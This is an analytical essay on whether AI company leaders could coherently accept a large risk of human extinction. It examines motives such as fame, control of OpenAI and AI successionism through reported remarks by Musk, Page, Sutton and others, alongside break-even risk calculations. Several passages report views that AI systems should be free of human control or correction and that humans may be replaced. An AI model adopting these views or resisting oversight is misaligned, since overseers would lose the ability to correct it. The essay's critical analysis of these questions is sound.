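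Suppose Achilles would give up 39 of his 40 remaining years for fame. A full life with fame is then worth 79 years without it, so he should accept a 49 percent risk of losing both life and fame. But he could trade his life for fame only because poets and their audience would outlive him, and human extinction would leave no one to remember him.

### What builders have said

Musk has come closest to describing the wish to be there. On 9 July 2025, at the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and said it would most likely be good. Even if it wasn't, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to that possibility. The remark expresses a wish to witness what happens, which a person can have without wanting to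 help bring it about. Musk did not say what risk he would take for it.

Tristan Harris, a critic of the AI companies who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has described a darker version of the same wish. In a November 2025 interview transcribed by Cockatoo, he said that people at the companies racing to build superintelligence feel they will die either way, so they "prefer to light the fire and see what happens". This is an opponent's description of a group, so it is weak evidence about any individual. Someone who does expect to die either way would weigh the risk differently, because they have little to lose by building.

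The best evidence for discovery as a motive comes from Geoffrey Hinton. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation at the Royal Society in London, in which Hinton told Bostrom that political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

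The magazine drew a comparison to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. Hinton used to paraphrase that line when people asked how he could work on something dangerous. He had stopped doing so by the time he left Google in 2023, according to *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*.

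Hinton's reply to Bostrom is unusually frank, but he was not accepting a risk like the executives'. In the same conversation he said that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", when he would have been over 120, and the danger he feared was oppression. Oppenheimer's line is even further from sincere acceptance. He was describing scientists who put off the question of consequences until the work is done, whereas someone who coherently accepts the risk has to weigh the sweetness against the danger before building. The New Yorker's *Are We Doomed* (2024) reports that Hinton later joked about his age instead. Asked about safeguards, he advised being seventy-six, and he told a student that AI was the first thing he had seen that "makes it good to be old".

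### The fight over control of OpenAI

The fullest record of builders arguing over control comes from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. During the dispute, OpenAI (2024) published emails from 2017, when the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company. On 13 September, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would "change quickly". He pictured a board that might grow to sixteen people if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world", and said he would not be comfortable with less than 25 percent influence on it.

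A week later Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman, told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk had said he didn't want that, but Sutskever answered that the negotiation had shown control to be extremely important to him. For example, Musk had said that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know who was in charge. In the same email, Sutskever told Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, that he and Brockman didn't understand why he too cared so much about the title, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Sutskever also admitted that hopes of a financial return had driven his and Brockman's own decisions. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

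Altman testified in court on 12 May 2026 that the co-founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk had said maybe it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman also said that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

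OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and Altman was defending himself against Musk when he described him. The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict doesn't settle whose account was right.

Even if every word is accurate, wanting control of an AI company is very different from being willing to risk extinction for it. People can also want control as a means to something else. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said he had been burned before by not having control and wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever also mentions in his email Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis would create an AI dictatorship, and someone with that fear might seek control to prevent one.

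Brockman showed some rivalry too. In a November 2017 journal entry, he wrote that if OpenAI met its fundraising goal, it would prove to Musk that "we can outperform him even at something he's great at". This is an ordinary wish for credit, and the entry doesn't show what he would risk for it.

### Is glory too small?

Many people will feel that one person's glory is absurdly small compared with the death of everyone alive. If every life counts equally, they are right. Even if a builder's glory were worth as much as ten thousand lives, it would justify only about a one in 800,000 risk of killing everyone.

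But that complaint is a moral one. A builder who cares more about their own fame than about a billion strangers can still have coherent values.

A more serious difficulty is that the builder may also care about other people. Someone with the appetite for fame in the Achilles example would trade 39 of their 40 remaining years for it. If they care about nobody else, they break even at a 49 percent risk of catastrophe. They should refuse a 25 percent risk once they value everyone else's survival at more than about 1.9 times their own, and a 10 percent risk once they value it at more than about 7.8 times. A parent who would die to save either of their two children is already past the 25 percent limit, even without counting friends or strangers. Credit alone can therefore justify the top of Amodei's range only for someone with an extraordinary hunger for fame and very weak ties to other people.

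### Builders who say they act for humanity

Nobody running a large AI company says they are doing it for glory. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) found in *Ego, fear and money* that the people who say they worry most about AI are among the most determined to build it, and that they justify this with the belief that they alone can keep it safe. DeepMind's founders thought that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, told the reporters that he didn't see this as "a contradictory position".

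If an AI company really is safer than every rival, concern for humanity and the desire for a legacy are both reasons for it to build. The belief that one's own company is the safest is therefore very convenient for anyone who wants the credit, and at most one of the competing companies can be right about it.

A builder who cares only about humanity's gain should step aside when a safer rival appears. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a similar promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with the right values if it came close to building AGI first. But a builder who values their own success at 1.4 and anyone else's at 1 would not step aside at a 25 percent risk, even for a rival who was certain to succeed safely.

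Brockman argued against such rivalry in an email to Musk on 31 January 2018: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wrote that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish, and gave this as one way to keep the "moral high ground", which he called the organisation's biggest tool. Concern for humanity was already hard to separate from concern for reputation in his email.

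A builder with mixed motives can be coherent, but the reason they give in public may not justify what they do. In the mixed example, humanity's gain justifies a risk of up to 17 percent, and the value the builder places on authorship raises the limit to 29 percent. If that builder goes ahead at 25 percent and says it is for everyone's benefit, they are taking a bigger risk than that benefit justifies.

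Legacy is even harder to use as a justification for the risk if the builder wants to deserve the credit, not just receive it. If the benefits to other people don't justify the risk, a builder who takes it and succeeds has risked other people's lives without good reason and been lucky. Survivors might admire the engineering, but they would have little reason to be grateful for the decision. The hope of deserving their gratitude therefore cannot make the gamble worth taking.

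## What Larry Page and Elon Musk are reported to have said

A builder who was content for machines to outlive humanity would see less to lose in human extinction. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is a common example because of a popular story in which he and Elon Musk argued about AI at a party. Musk said he wanted humans to survive, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring his own kind. According to the fullest eyewitness account, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good, though the popular story makes it easy to conclude that he knew AI might wipe people out and didn't mind.

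### The accounts

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was at the party. Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that Musk and his then wife, Talulah Riley, hosted it in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Page told Tegmark that whether machines would be conscious was a red herring. Later that night, Page and Musk debated AI into the early hours while a growing circle of guests listened.

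In Tegmark's summary, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step in the cosmic evolution". He thought the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free instead of trying to stop or enslave them. He also thought that life ought to spread through the galaxy and could do so only in digital form. Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times, Page accused Musk of being "specieist".

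Metz and colleagues described the argument in a December 2023 New York Times investigation into the rivalries behind the AI companies. They spoke to two guests and also dated the argument to July 2015. By their account, Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources, with the best one winning. Musk replied that if that happened, humanity was doomed.

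Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, which Isaacson did not attend. In this account, Musk warns that AI might make humans irrelevant or even extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence and even consciousness, since that would be the next stage of evolution. Page sounds more willing to see humans replaced in this version than in any other.

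Musk gave his own account under oath on 28 April 2026, his first day of testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk described a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. Musk said that he worried Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, and that Page then called him a specieist.

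None of these accounts comes from Page himself. In March 2014, however, he told the journalist Charlie Rose in an interview at the TED conference that Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", and called this "a worthy goal". Page was complimenting a friend's company, so the remark is weak evidence, but he doesn't sound indifferent to whether people survive.

The witnesses had their own interests. Musk was seeking more than $150 billion in damages, and it helped his case to show that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity from Google. He also runs a competing AI company, and OpenAI's lead lawyer told the jury that the suit was "sour grapes". Tegmark's views on the dangers of AI were closer to Musk's than to Page's, and Musk had pledged money to his institute's research programme six months before the party. But Tegmark writes warmly about Page, whom he calls thoughtful and soft-spoken,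 and he had no stake in a lawsuit. His book appeared two years after the party, while the other accounts came at least eight years after it. His description of Page's position is probably the best available, though it is a summary rather than a transcript.

### Was it 2013 or 2015?

Tegmark's exact date, the Times and Musk's testimony all point to 2015, but there may have been more than one such argument. Musk told the story again in a podcast interview for the American magazine Tablet, released on 1 December 2026. In the edited Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he recalls staying at Page's house once or twice a month and discussing the future of AI with him dozens or even hundreds of times. With that many conversations, they could easily have had the same quarrel in 2013 and again in 2015.

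According to Roytburg, Musk testified that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". But in emails that the lawsuit made public, Sam Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk on 25 May 2015, so that someone other than Google would develop AI first. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. If Page first used the word on 18 July, the insult came more than three weeks after that plan. It may still have strengthened Musk's resolve. In the Tablet interview he called it the last straw, which fits the emails better than his testimony does.

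### Why "almost certain to be good" is not a 25 percent gamble

Someone can sincerely accept a 10 to 25 percent risk of catastrophe only if they believe the risk is that high, and on Tegmark's account, Page didn't. If "almost certain" success means a 98 percent chance, the remaining risk is 2 percent, and success has to add only one forty-ninth of the value a catastrophe would destroy for the gamble to break even. Almost anyone who expects AI to bring cures and wealth could accept that risk without being indifferent to humanity.

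However, "good" could mean that Page expected people to be fine, or that he thought a future without people could be good. In the second case, he and Musk could have agreed about what was likely to happen and still disagreed about whether the risk was acceptable.

Suppose AI has a 75 percent chance of leading to a world in which people and machines flourish together, a 20 percent chance of replacing people with a rich machine civilisation, and a 5 percent chance of leaving nothing of value. Suppose also that survival without advanced AI has a value of 1 and flourishing together has a value of 1.3.

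A person's p(doom) depends partly on what they count as doom. Someone who sees no value in a world without humans faces a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, so building is worth 0.75 × 1.3, or 0.975, slightly less than the value of 1 for holding back. Someone who values the machine civilisation as highly as the shared world faces a risk of only 5 percent, so building is worth 0.95 × 1.3, or 1.235. Building breaks even if the machine civilisation is worth 0.125.

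Tegmark's summary allows both meanings. "Desirable next step" sounds like a judgment about value, but a next step need not replace the one before it. In Tegmark's history of life, humans came billions of years after bacteria, which are still everywhere.

According to Tegmark, Page's main worries were that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia and that the military might take over AI. His worry about the military shows that he didn't think every use of AI would turn out well. His worry about delay makes sense only if he thought waiting would do little for safety, since a few years' delay matters very little to someone who wants life to fill the galaxy. Tegmark doesn't list human extinction among Page's main worries, but that could be because Page thought it very unlikely or because he didn't think it very bad.

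Musk's question was therefore the right one, and Tegmark's account of the evening doesn't include an answer. If Page was wrong, his mistake may have been about the odds. Critics of his values need evidence that he would have gone ahead even if he had thought human extinction likely, and only Isaacson's version comes close to providing it.

### What "specieist" could mean

The usual spelling is "speciesist". The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 for prejudice against animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made the word famous. Singer argued that equal interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. He was opposing cruelty to animals and did not conclude that animals should replace people.

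The accounts attribute four claims to Page that the popular story tends to run together:

| Claim | Account | Does it imply accepting human extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon-based life can matter as much as carbon-based life | Tegmark, Isaacson | No, because humans would still matter equally |
| Digital minds should be free | Tegmark | No, but it does imply giving up control over them |
| The best intelligence will win a competition for resources | New York Times | Only if it should win and the losers die |
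| Humans will merge with machines | New York Times | No, unless people who refuse to merge die out |

Believing that humans and machines matter equally does not imply that machines may replace humans. Someone who believes that Italians matter exactly as much as the French would not be comforted, if every Italian died, to learn that the French population had grown. To find human extinction acceptable, Page would also have to believe that new lives can make up for the loss of existing ones. On the person-affecting view they cannot, so someone who holds that view should regard the death of eight billion people as a total loss, even if they have no bias against silicon and a trillion happy machines came afterwards. Accepting the charge of specieism can make a catastrophe seem less bad only on the impersonal view.

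Page's remark about consciousness makes even the claim of equal worth harder to interpret. In Isaacson's version, he argues that consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable as consciousness in a human. That argument applies only to conscious machines, but he told Tegmark over dinner that whether they would be conscious was a red herring. He may have meant only that a machine's abilities don't depend on whether it has experiences. If he meant that its value doesn't depend on them either, he was making a much stranger claim, which implies that a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing would count as a success.

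Giving digital minds freedom would be risky, since people could no longer switch them off or correct them. But a right to freedom does not normally include a right to kill, and the duty to respect that freedom begins only when the minds exist. A builder who thinks confining a digital mind would be wrong, and who sees a 25 percent chance that a free one would kill everyone, has a good reason not to create it.

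Page's claim about a competition for resources comes closest to accepting extinction. As the Times describes it, he was making a prediction, and people can predict an outcome without wanting it. But he thought his utopia was worth pursuing, so he presumably didn't dread the result. Still, winning a competition for resources shows only that the winner is good at getting resources. Rats carried by ships to remote islands have wiped out many bird species, and few people think the islands are better for it. Someone who welcomed victory by the "best" intelligence would need a separate reason to believe that the winner would be worth having.

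A species can lose a competition and survive, as chimpanzees have after losing most of their forests to humans. Whether a similar fate for humanity would be a catastrophe depends on how well people lived and how much they minded losing control of their future.

Musk himself wants humans to merge with machines. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Elon Musk’s*, he calls this the best case. He told the court that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, pursues AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis". He also has a broad idea of who counts as human. When the Tablet interviewer asked about someone whose entire DNA had been rewritten, Musk replied that the person would still be human if they behaved like everyone else in every ordinary test. He and Page would probably have disagreed here only about whether the merger would happen and whether everyone would be able to join it.

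### Musk's defence of humanity

In Isaacson's version, Musk calls human consciousness a precious flicker of light in the universe and says people should not let it go out. He answers the insult by agreeing that he is pro-human. In the Tablet interview, he remembers telling Page that the future must include humans, not only machine consciousness. He says that when Page called him a specieist, he asked which team Page was on.

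In his answer to Page, Musk in effect admits to being a specieist in Roytburg's sense, someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future. The same answer is a good defence if the word has Tegmark's meaning, which is treating some forms of life as inferior just because they are made of silicon. A parent can favour their own child without thinking that other children are inferior, and Musk could likewise be on humanity's team without believing that a digital mind is worth less.

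Musk doesn't seem to have a settled argument that human consciousness is worth more. Christianity Daily's *Elon Musk Sees “Good Chance” Humans Were Created* (2026) reports that when Tablet interviewer Liel Leibovitz pressed him on this, Musk replied that humans may well have been created in the image of God. He compared this with Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, which his engineers are building in the image of humans. But if being made in a creator's image gives someone special worth, Optimus would seem to have some too.

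Musk doesn't need such an argument to refuse the gamble. Someone can coherently want humanity to survive because it is theirs. That loyalty lowers the value they place on a world run by AI successors, so they should accept less risk. But it is puzzling for Musk to combine this loyalty with the estimate he gave in March 2024 of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "will end humanity". Someone with this loyalty who builds AI anyway has to believe that success would be worth the risk to humans, or that others would build it regardless.

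In October 2026, Musk gave the second reason to Isaacson, who was now interviewing him for a podcast. According to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), another translated interview, he said that the threat to human survival was still real but that no individual could stop the race. He said a person could either watch or take part, and that taking part might offer a chance to influence its direction.

He also said that humans could not expect to stay in control of a superintelligence. He said it would treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching them from a distance without trying to rule them. He hoped that an AI built to seek the truth and be curious about the universe would find human civilisation too interesting to destroy. This is close to the view that Tegmark attributes to Page, since both men expect digital minds to be free of human control and hope that they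 will turn out well. Musk is far less confident that they will, and he still says that he wants humans to be there.

### The biological bootloader

On 3 August 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was becoming more probable. A bootloader is a small program that loads the operating system when a computer is switched on and then has no further function. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* opens with Musk's message. In 2014 he clearly meant the comparison as a warning. In April 2025 he wrote that humanity increasingly appeared to be such a bootloader.

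In a post on 5 October 2026, Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for a "biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as recasting his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

The post could mean that humanity will have done its job once superintelligence reaches the stars, whatever happens to people afterwards. If so, Musk had adopted something like the position the popular story attributes to Page. Some human extinctions would then be far from a total loss by his values, and his break-even risk would be higher.

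On a narrower reading, Musk means only that if humanity is just a bootloader, the best it can hope for is that whatever it starts will run well. He could believe that without being content for humanity to be a bootloader. The post may also be about a future in which people travel with the machines. Musk also has a commercial reason to like the idea of superintelligence in space, because SpaceX plans to put AI computing in orbit.

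Musk came closest to a clarification eight weeks later in the Tablet interview, when Leibovitz asked whether being a bootloader would be a tragedy or a law of nature, referring to the general idea rather than the October post. Musk replied that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but that humans should not bow out. The future he likes best is the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish. Earlier in the interview, he said that all his companies are meant to spread human consciousness as far as possible, and he mocked people who think the Earth would be better off with nobody on it.

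These answers are strong evidence that he would not be satisfied with a galaxy of machines and no people. But one of his reasons for keeping humans around is less reassuring. In Huxiu's translation, he says that nobody yet knows how robust digital intelligence is, while humans are resilient and well adapted to the Earth, so they should remain as a last line of safety. People would no longer be needed as a backup if the machines proved able to look after themselves. His loyalty to humanity would still give him a reason to want people around, but the machines would have to share that loyalty.

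## Accepting AI as humanity's successor

Musk says he wants people to be there when machine intelligence spreads through space. Successionists, who include some AI researchers and philosophers, would be content with a future without people, and a few would prefer it. The risk their view justifies depends on which version of it an AI developer holds and on what the successors turn out to be like.

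### Four claims under one name

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes Vox's definition of AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir" and that we should hand over the world to it, even if we go extinct. In practice, people use "successionism" for at least four claims.

| Claim | What it implies about a world of AI without humans |
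|---|---|
| Replacement is inevitable | Nothing about its value, because this is a forecast |
| Replacement is permissible | Bringing it about need not be wrong, but it could still be a great loss |
| Replacement is good | It is at least as good as human survival |
| Replacement is good if the successor meets a standard | Its value depends on which AI takes over |

A builder's break-even risk rises only if they see value in the world that replaces ours. Believing that this replacement is inevitable does not raise it, because someone can expect an outcome without welcoming it.

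Successionism also differs from the hope of becoming a machine oneself, either by copying one's mind into a computer (uploading) or by merging one's brain with a computer. Torres notes that many people who want this reject AI successionism because they want to continue existing in another form. Sam Altman, whom Torres does not consider a successionist, signed up with a startup that plans to preserve his brain for uploading.

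Someone who thinks an upload is the same person as the original would count a world of uploads as a success. Torres (2025) argues in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that an upload can't be the same person, because computers could run one copy of you in France and another in China, and you can't be in both places. Derek Parfit thought that this might not matter much, since all we want from survival may be that someone with our memories and intentions carries on. If Torres is right and it does matter, a builder who hopes to upload everyone is planning what would be a catastrophe, even though the builder would see it as a success.

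Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) raises a more practical objection to merging with AI. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, although surgeons could have implanted some of them. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period for human-AI hybrids to be over before merging becomes possible.

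Torres doubts that ordinary humans would last long alongside uploaded or enhanced ones, because ordinary humans would be useless and would take up resources. That assumes the new beings would keep only what was useful to them. But people look after retired parents who no longer produce anything, so the outcome would depend on what the new beings cared about.

### What the successor has to be worth

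Suppose human survival is worth 1 without advanced AI and 1.1 with successful AI. The break-even risk then depends on how much the builder values a world of AI without humans.

| Value of a world of AI without humans | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 67% |
| 1 or more | Any risk |

So a builder with very modest hopes for AI can accept the top of Amodei's range if they value the successors' world at 70 percent of ours. If they value it at more than 110 percent of ours, they prefer replacement to success, so they should hope that humanity dies out and would have to regard research on keeping humans alive as a mistake.

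These values have to include the loss of everyone who dies in the takeover. Suppose the remaining lives of people now alive account for 30 percent of what is at stake and later generations for the rest. If AI successors fully compensated for the loss of later generations but not for the deaths, their world would be worth 0.7, and the break-even risk would be 25 percent. To accept a 67 percent risk, the builder would have to think that the eight billion people now alive account for only 5 percent of what is at stake. On the person-affecting view they account for all of it, and the break-even risk falls back to 9 percent.

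The successor might also be worthless. An AI could be excellent at engineering but feel nothing, or it could spend the next billion years on something pointless. The table shows how quickly the break-even risk falls as the probability of a worthless successor rises, if such a successor is assigned a value of 0.

| Chance that the successor is worth having | Worthy successor valued at 0.7 | At 0.95 | At 1 |
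|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 67% | Any risk |
| 90% | 21% | 41% | 50% |
| 75% | 17% | 26% | 29% |
| 50% | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| 25% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

Someone who would have accepted any risk should accept only 50 percent if they see a one-in-ten chance that the successor won't be worthy. If they see a 50 percent chance of that, the risk they should accept hardly depends on which of these three values they started with. The exception is a builder who values a worthy successor far more than human survival. If they think a galaxy of happy machines would be 100 times as good, they should accept any risk for a 1 percent chance of it, much as a planner with log utility accepts any risk for infinite consumption.

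Nobody knows how likely an AI successor is to be conscious. Alexander says we will be lucky if all sophisticated information processing produces consciousness, because any AI able to outcompete us will then have it. But he says it may also come from only a few kinds of processing. He observes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AI has nothing like them.

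Successionists also have an unusually strong reason to be patient. Their view raises the break-even risk only if they count beings who do not exist yet, and anyone who counts the next billion years loses almost nothing by starting ten years late. For a builder who values the successors' world at 0.95, waiting a decade would add 0.0225 to the expected value of building if it cut the risk of extinction from 25 percent to 10 percent. The gain would be 0.165 for someone who sees no value in successors, but even 0.0225 is about two million times the value lost to the delay. Successionism can therefore hardly ever justify refusing to wait, although it can justify a large risk when the alternative is never building AI.

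### Mind children

The robotics pioneer Hans Moravec thought of intelligent machines as our children. In 1987 he predicted that they would grow into something transcending everything we know, and that we could "take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants" (reported by Wright in *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, 2026). He later called them "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form" (quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, 2025). Moravec also expected people to move their own minds into machines, so his vision combines succession with uploading.

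He argues that if inheriting our knowledge and character, rather than our genes, makes something our descendant, then machines built in our image qualify. He concludes that we should be glad when they surpass us, as good parents are when their children surpass them.

In an essay for Arena Magazine, Ginevra Lily Davis writes that she does not expect a superintelligence developed from today's models to be an alien mind, because these models learn from an enormous collection of human writing, including textbooks, novels and stray tweets. She compares humanity to the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island and left their old cultures behind to give their children a better life.

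But those immigrants lived to see their children grow up, and the children did not need them to die. Kulveit objects to successionism on grounds of legitimacy, because most people want their own, ordinary children to inherit the future and successionism denies them that. Learning from human writing also doesn't guarantee that an AI will care about what the writers cared about.

Davis goes further and suggests that creating superintelligence could be the purpose of human life, since greater minds might discover whatever meaning the universe has. She considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment in which we learn that aliens bred us for food. That would explain why we exist, but nobody would embrace it as the meaning of life. As she recognises, we also want our purpose to be good. Her proposal therefore can't show that a superintelligence would be worth dying out for, because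 it has to assume this.

The economist Robin Hanson compares AIs to ordinary descendants in essays such as "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (2023). Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries and would keep changing without AI, so our distant biological descendants might seem as strange to us as intelligent machines. Hanson thinks that if we can accept that, we have little reason to be horrified by artificial descendants.

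This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that people like us would run the world forever without AI. But a person can also treat both kinds of strange descendant alike by caring about neither. For that person, only the next few generations matter and a world of AI without humans is worth nothing, so the break-even risk is again 9 percent.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the technique of training AI through rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that digital intelligence or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed us:

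1. No government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step doesn't show that restricting AI is impossible, because countries can agree on a restriction while disagreeing about how to run the world. Every country joined the treaty to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, though AI would be much harder to restrict. The last step doesn't imply extinction, since beings can gain most of the power without killing everyone else.

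If succession by machines is inevitable, holding back only delays it by a few decades or centuries. That makes holding back less valuable, but this is a version of the argument that others would build AI anyway, and it is not a reason to favour the machines.

Sutton has a separate reason for welcoming AI successors. He divides the history of the universe into four stages: dust that formed stars, then planets, then life, and now beings that other beings have designed. Until now, he says, we could make intelligent beings only by having children, without understanding how their intelligence worked. He thinks we should be proud of starting the next stage. In *The future of AI*, a talk on 10 February, Sutton (2026) recommended embracing AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

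A stage can be important without being good, just as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs also began a new era. Sutton partly accepts this, since he told Patel that succession could turn out badly. He also said that we can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to celebrate or strangers to fear. Patel replied that kinship would be little reason to welcome a successor, because the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand them the future.

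Sutton then said that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people". An AI takeover that killed everyone would fail that condition. But according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also argues that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that people should not resist their rise. People who had given up control over such systems would have to rely on them to keep the change voluntary.

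Sutton told Patel that the current state of the world is "pretty bad", which made him more open to change. That view could justify a large risk even without successionism. Suppose a builder shares it and values human survival without AI at 0.8 instead of 1, while still valuing successful AI at 1.1 and human extinction at 0, even if AI survives. The break-even risk is then 27 percent, just above the top of Amodei's range.

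### Shiller's case for dying out

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) is the most careful defence of replacement. He assumes we will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant trait we have, including consciousness, love and an appreciation of beauty. He also assumes we could fairly easily leave out our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and unreasonable desires.

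Shiller then adds the Future Beneficence Principle, under which we ought to make future generations much better off if we can do so without giving up very much ourselves, even if this changes who those future beings are. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and well-designed artificial beings could get better lives out of them than we do. He concludes that once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and leave the planet to them.

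Shiller's argument for the principle starts from the claim that it would be wrong to make life much worse for future generations in return for a small benefit to ourselves. As in Parfit's case of the country that uses up its resources, the reason it is wrong has to be that the future contains less well-being than it could have. Shiller sees no good reason why that should count against lowering future well-being but not in favour of raising it.

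On Roberts's account of possible people, we have no duty to make room for an artificial being that we never build, because it would not exist to suffer any loss. Shiller says that the view that we owe little to future generations is extreme and has few adherents, but Roberts's version is fairly moderate, since it still requires us to treat well the people we do create.

Shiller answers several other objections. If some imperfections make life richer, as when people overcome obstacles, designers could give artificial beings the most useful ones. He also thinks evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of misery. In his view, starting from scratch would be easier than perfecting ourselves, and human bodies would still need a lot of food and space. If humans add to the world's diversity, a few small communities would be enough.

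His proposal rules out force and suicide. He imagines people having fewer children, or artificial ones, until no humans are left. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether anyone would be obliged to take part, and says that a right to reproductive freedom may allow people to keep having children.

Under these conditions, the argument does not support a builder who accepts a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when existing people would lose comparatively little, and here eight billion of them would die. The replacement Shiller describes could also wait until designers knew how to make beings with better lives than ours.

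The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful by giving us a "collective afterlife", a set of human-like lives that continue after we die. This is close to Scheffler's point about how much we rely on other people outliving us. It could also comfort a builder who wants lasting fame, since machines might remember them after humanity had gone. But artificial offspring could provide this afterlife while living alongside human children, so Danaher's argument doesn't require AI to replace humanity.

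### A worthy successor

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organises symposiums on what he calls a "worthy successor". Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes this as an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In a message that Kulveit quotes, Faggella describes a being "above man as man is above rodents". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella calls what the successor should carry forward "potentia", which Shapiro takes to mean something like the spark of life.

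Faggella can regard many possible AI takeovers as disasters because he requires the successor to be worthy. His position therefore depends on what counts as worthy. Superiority alone is a poor standard, since rodents have gained very little from humans' greater intelligence and power.

Alexander's standard is more detailed. He would want a successor to be conscious, and would accept it more easily if it consisted of distinct individuals rather than a single hive mind. He also hopes it would care about things like art, science and philosophy. Any powerful AI would study physics because it is useful. But music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and an AI optimised for one goal might have no use for it.

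Doubts about each requirement combine to lower the break-even risk. Suppose each of the three has a 90 percent chance of being met, independently of the others, and a successor is worth 0.95 if it meets all three and nothing otherwise. The chance of meeting all three is then 73 percent, and the break-even risk is just under 25 percent. If each chance is 80 percent, the break-even risk is 16 percent.

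Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that did not want to replace us by force. This is his last requirement, and the hardest one for a builder. He asks us to imagine an advanced alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes of their own, yet nearly everyone would want humanity to defeat them. He argues that beings who would do such a thing are not as superior as they think.

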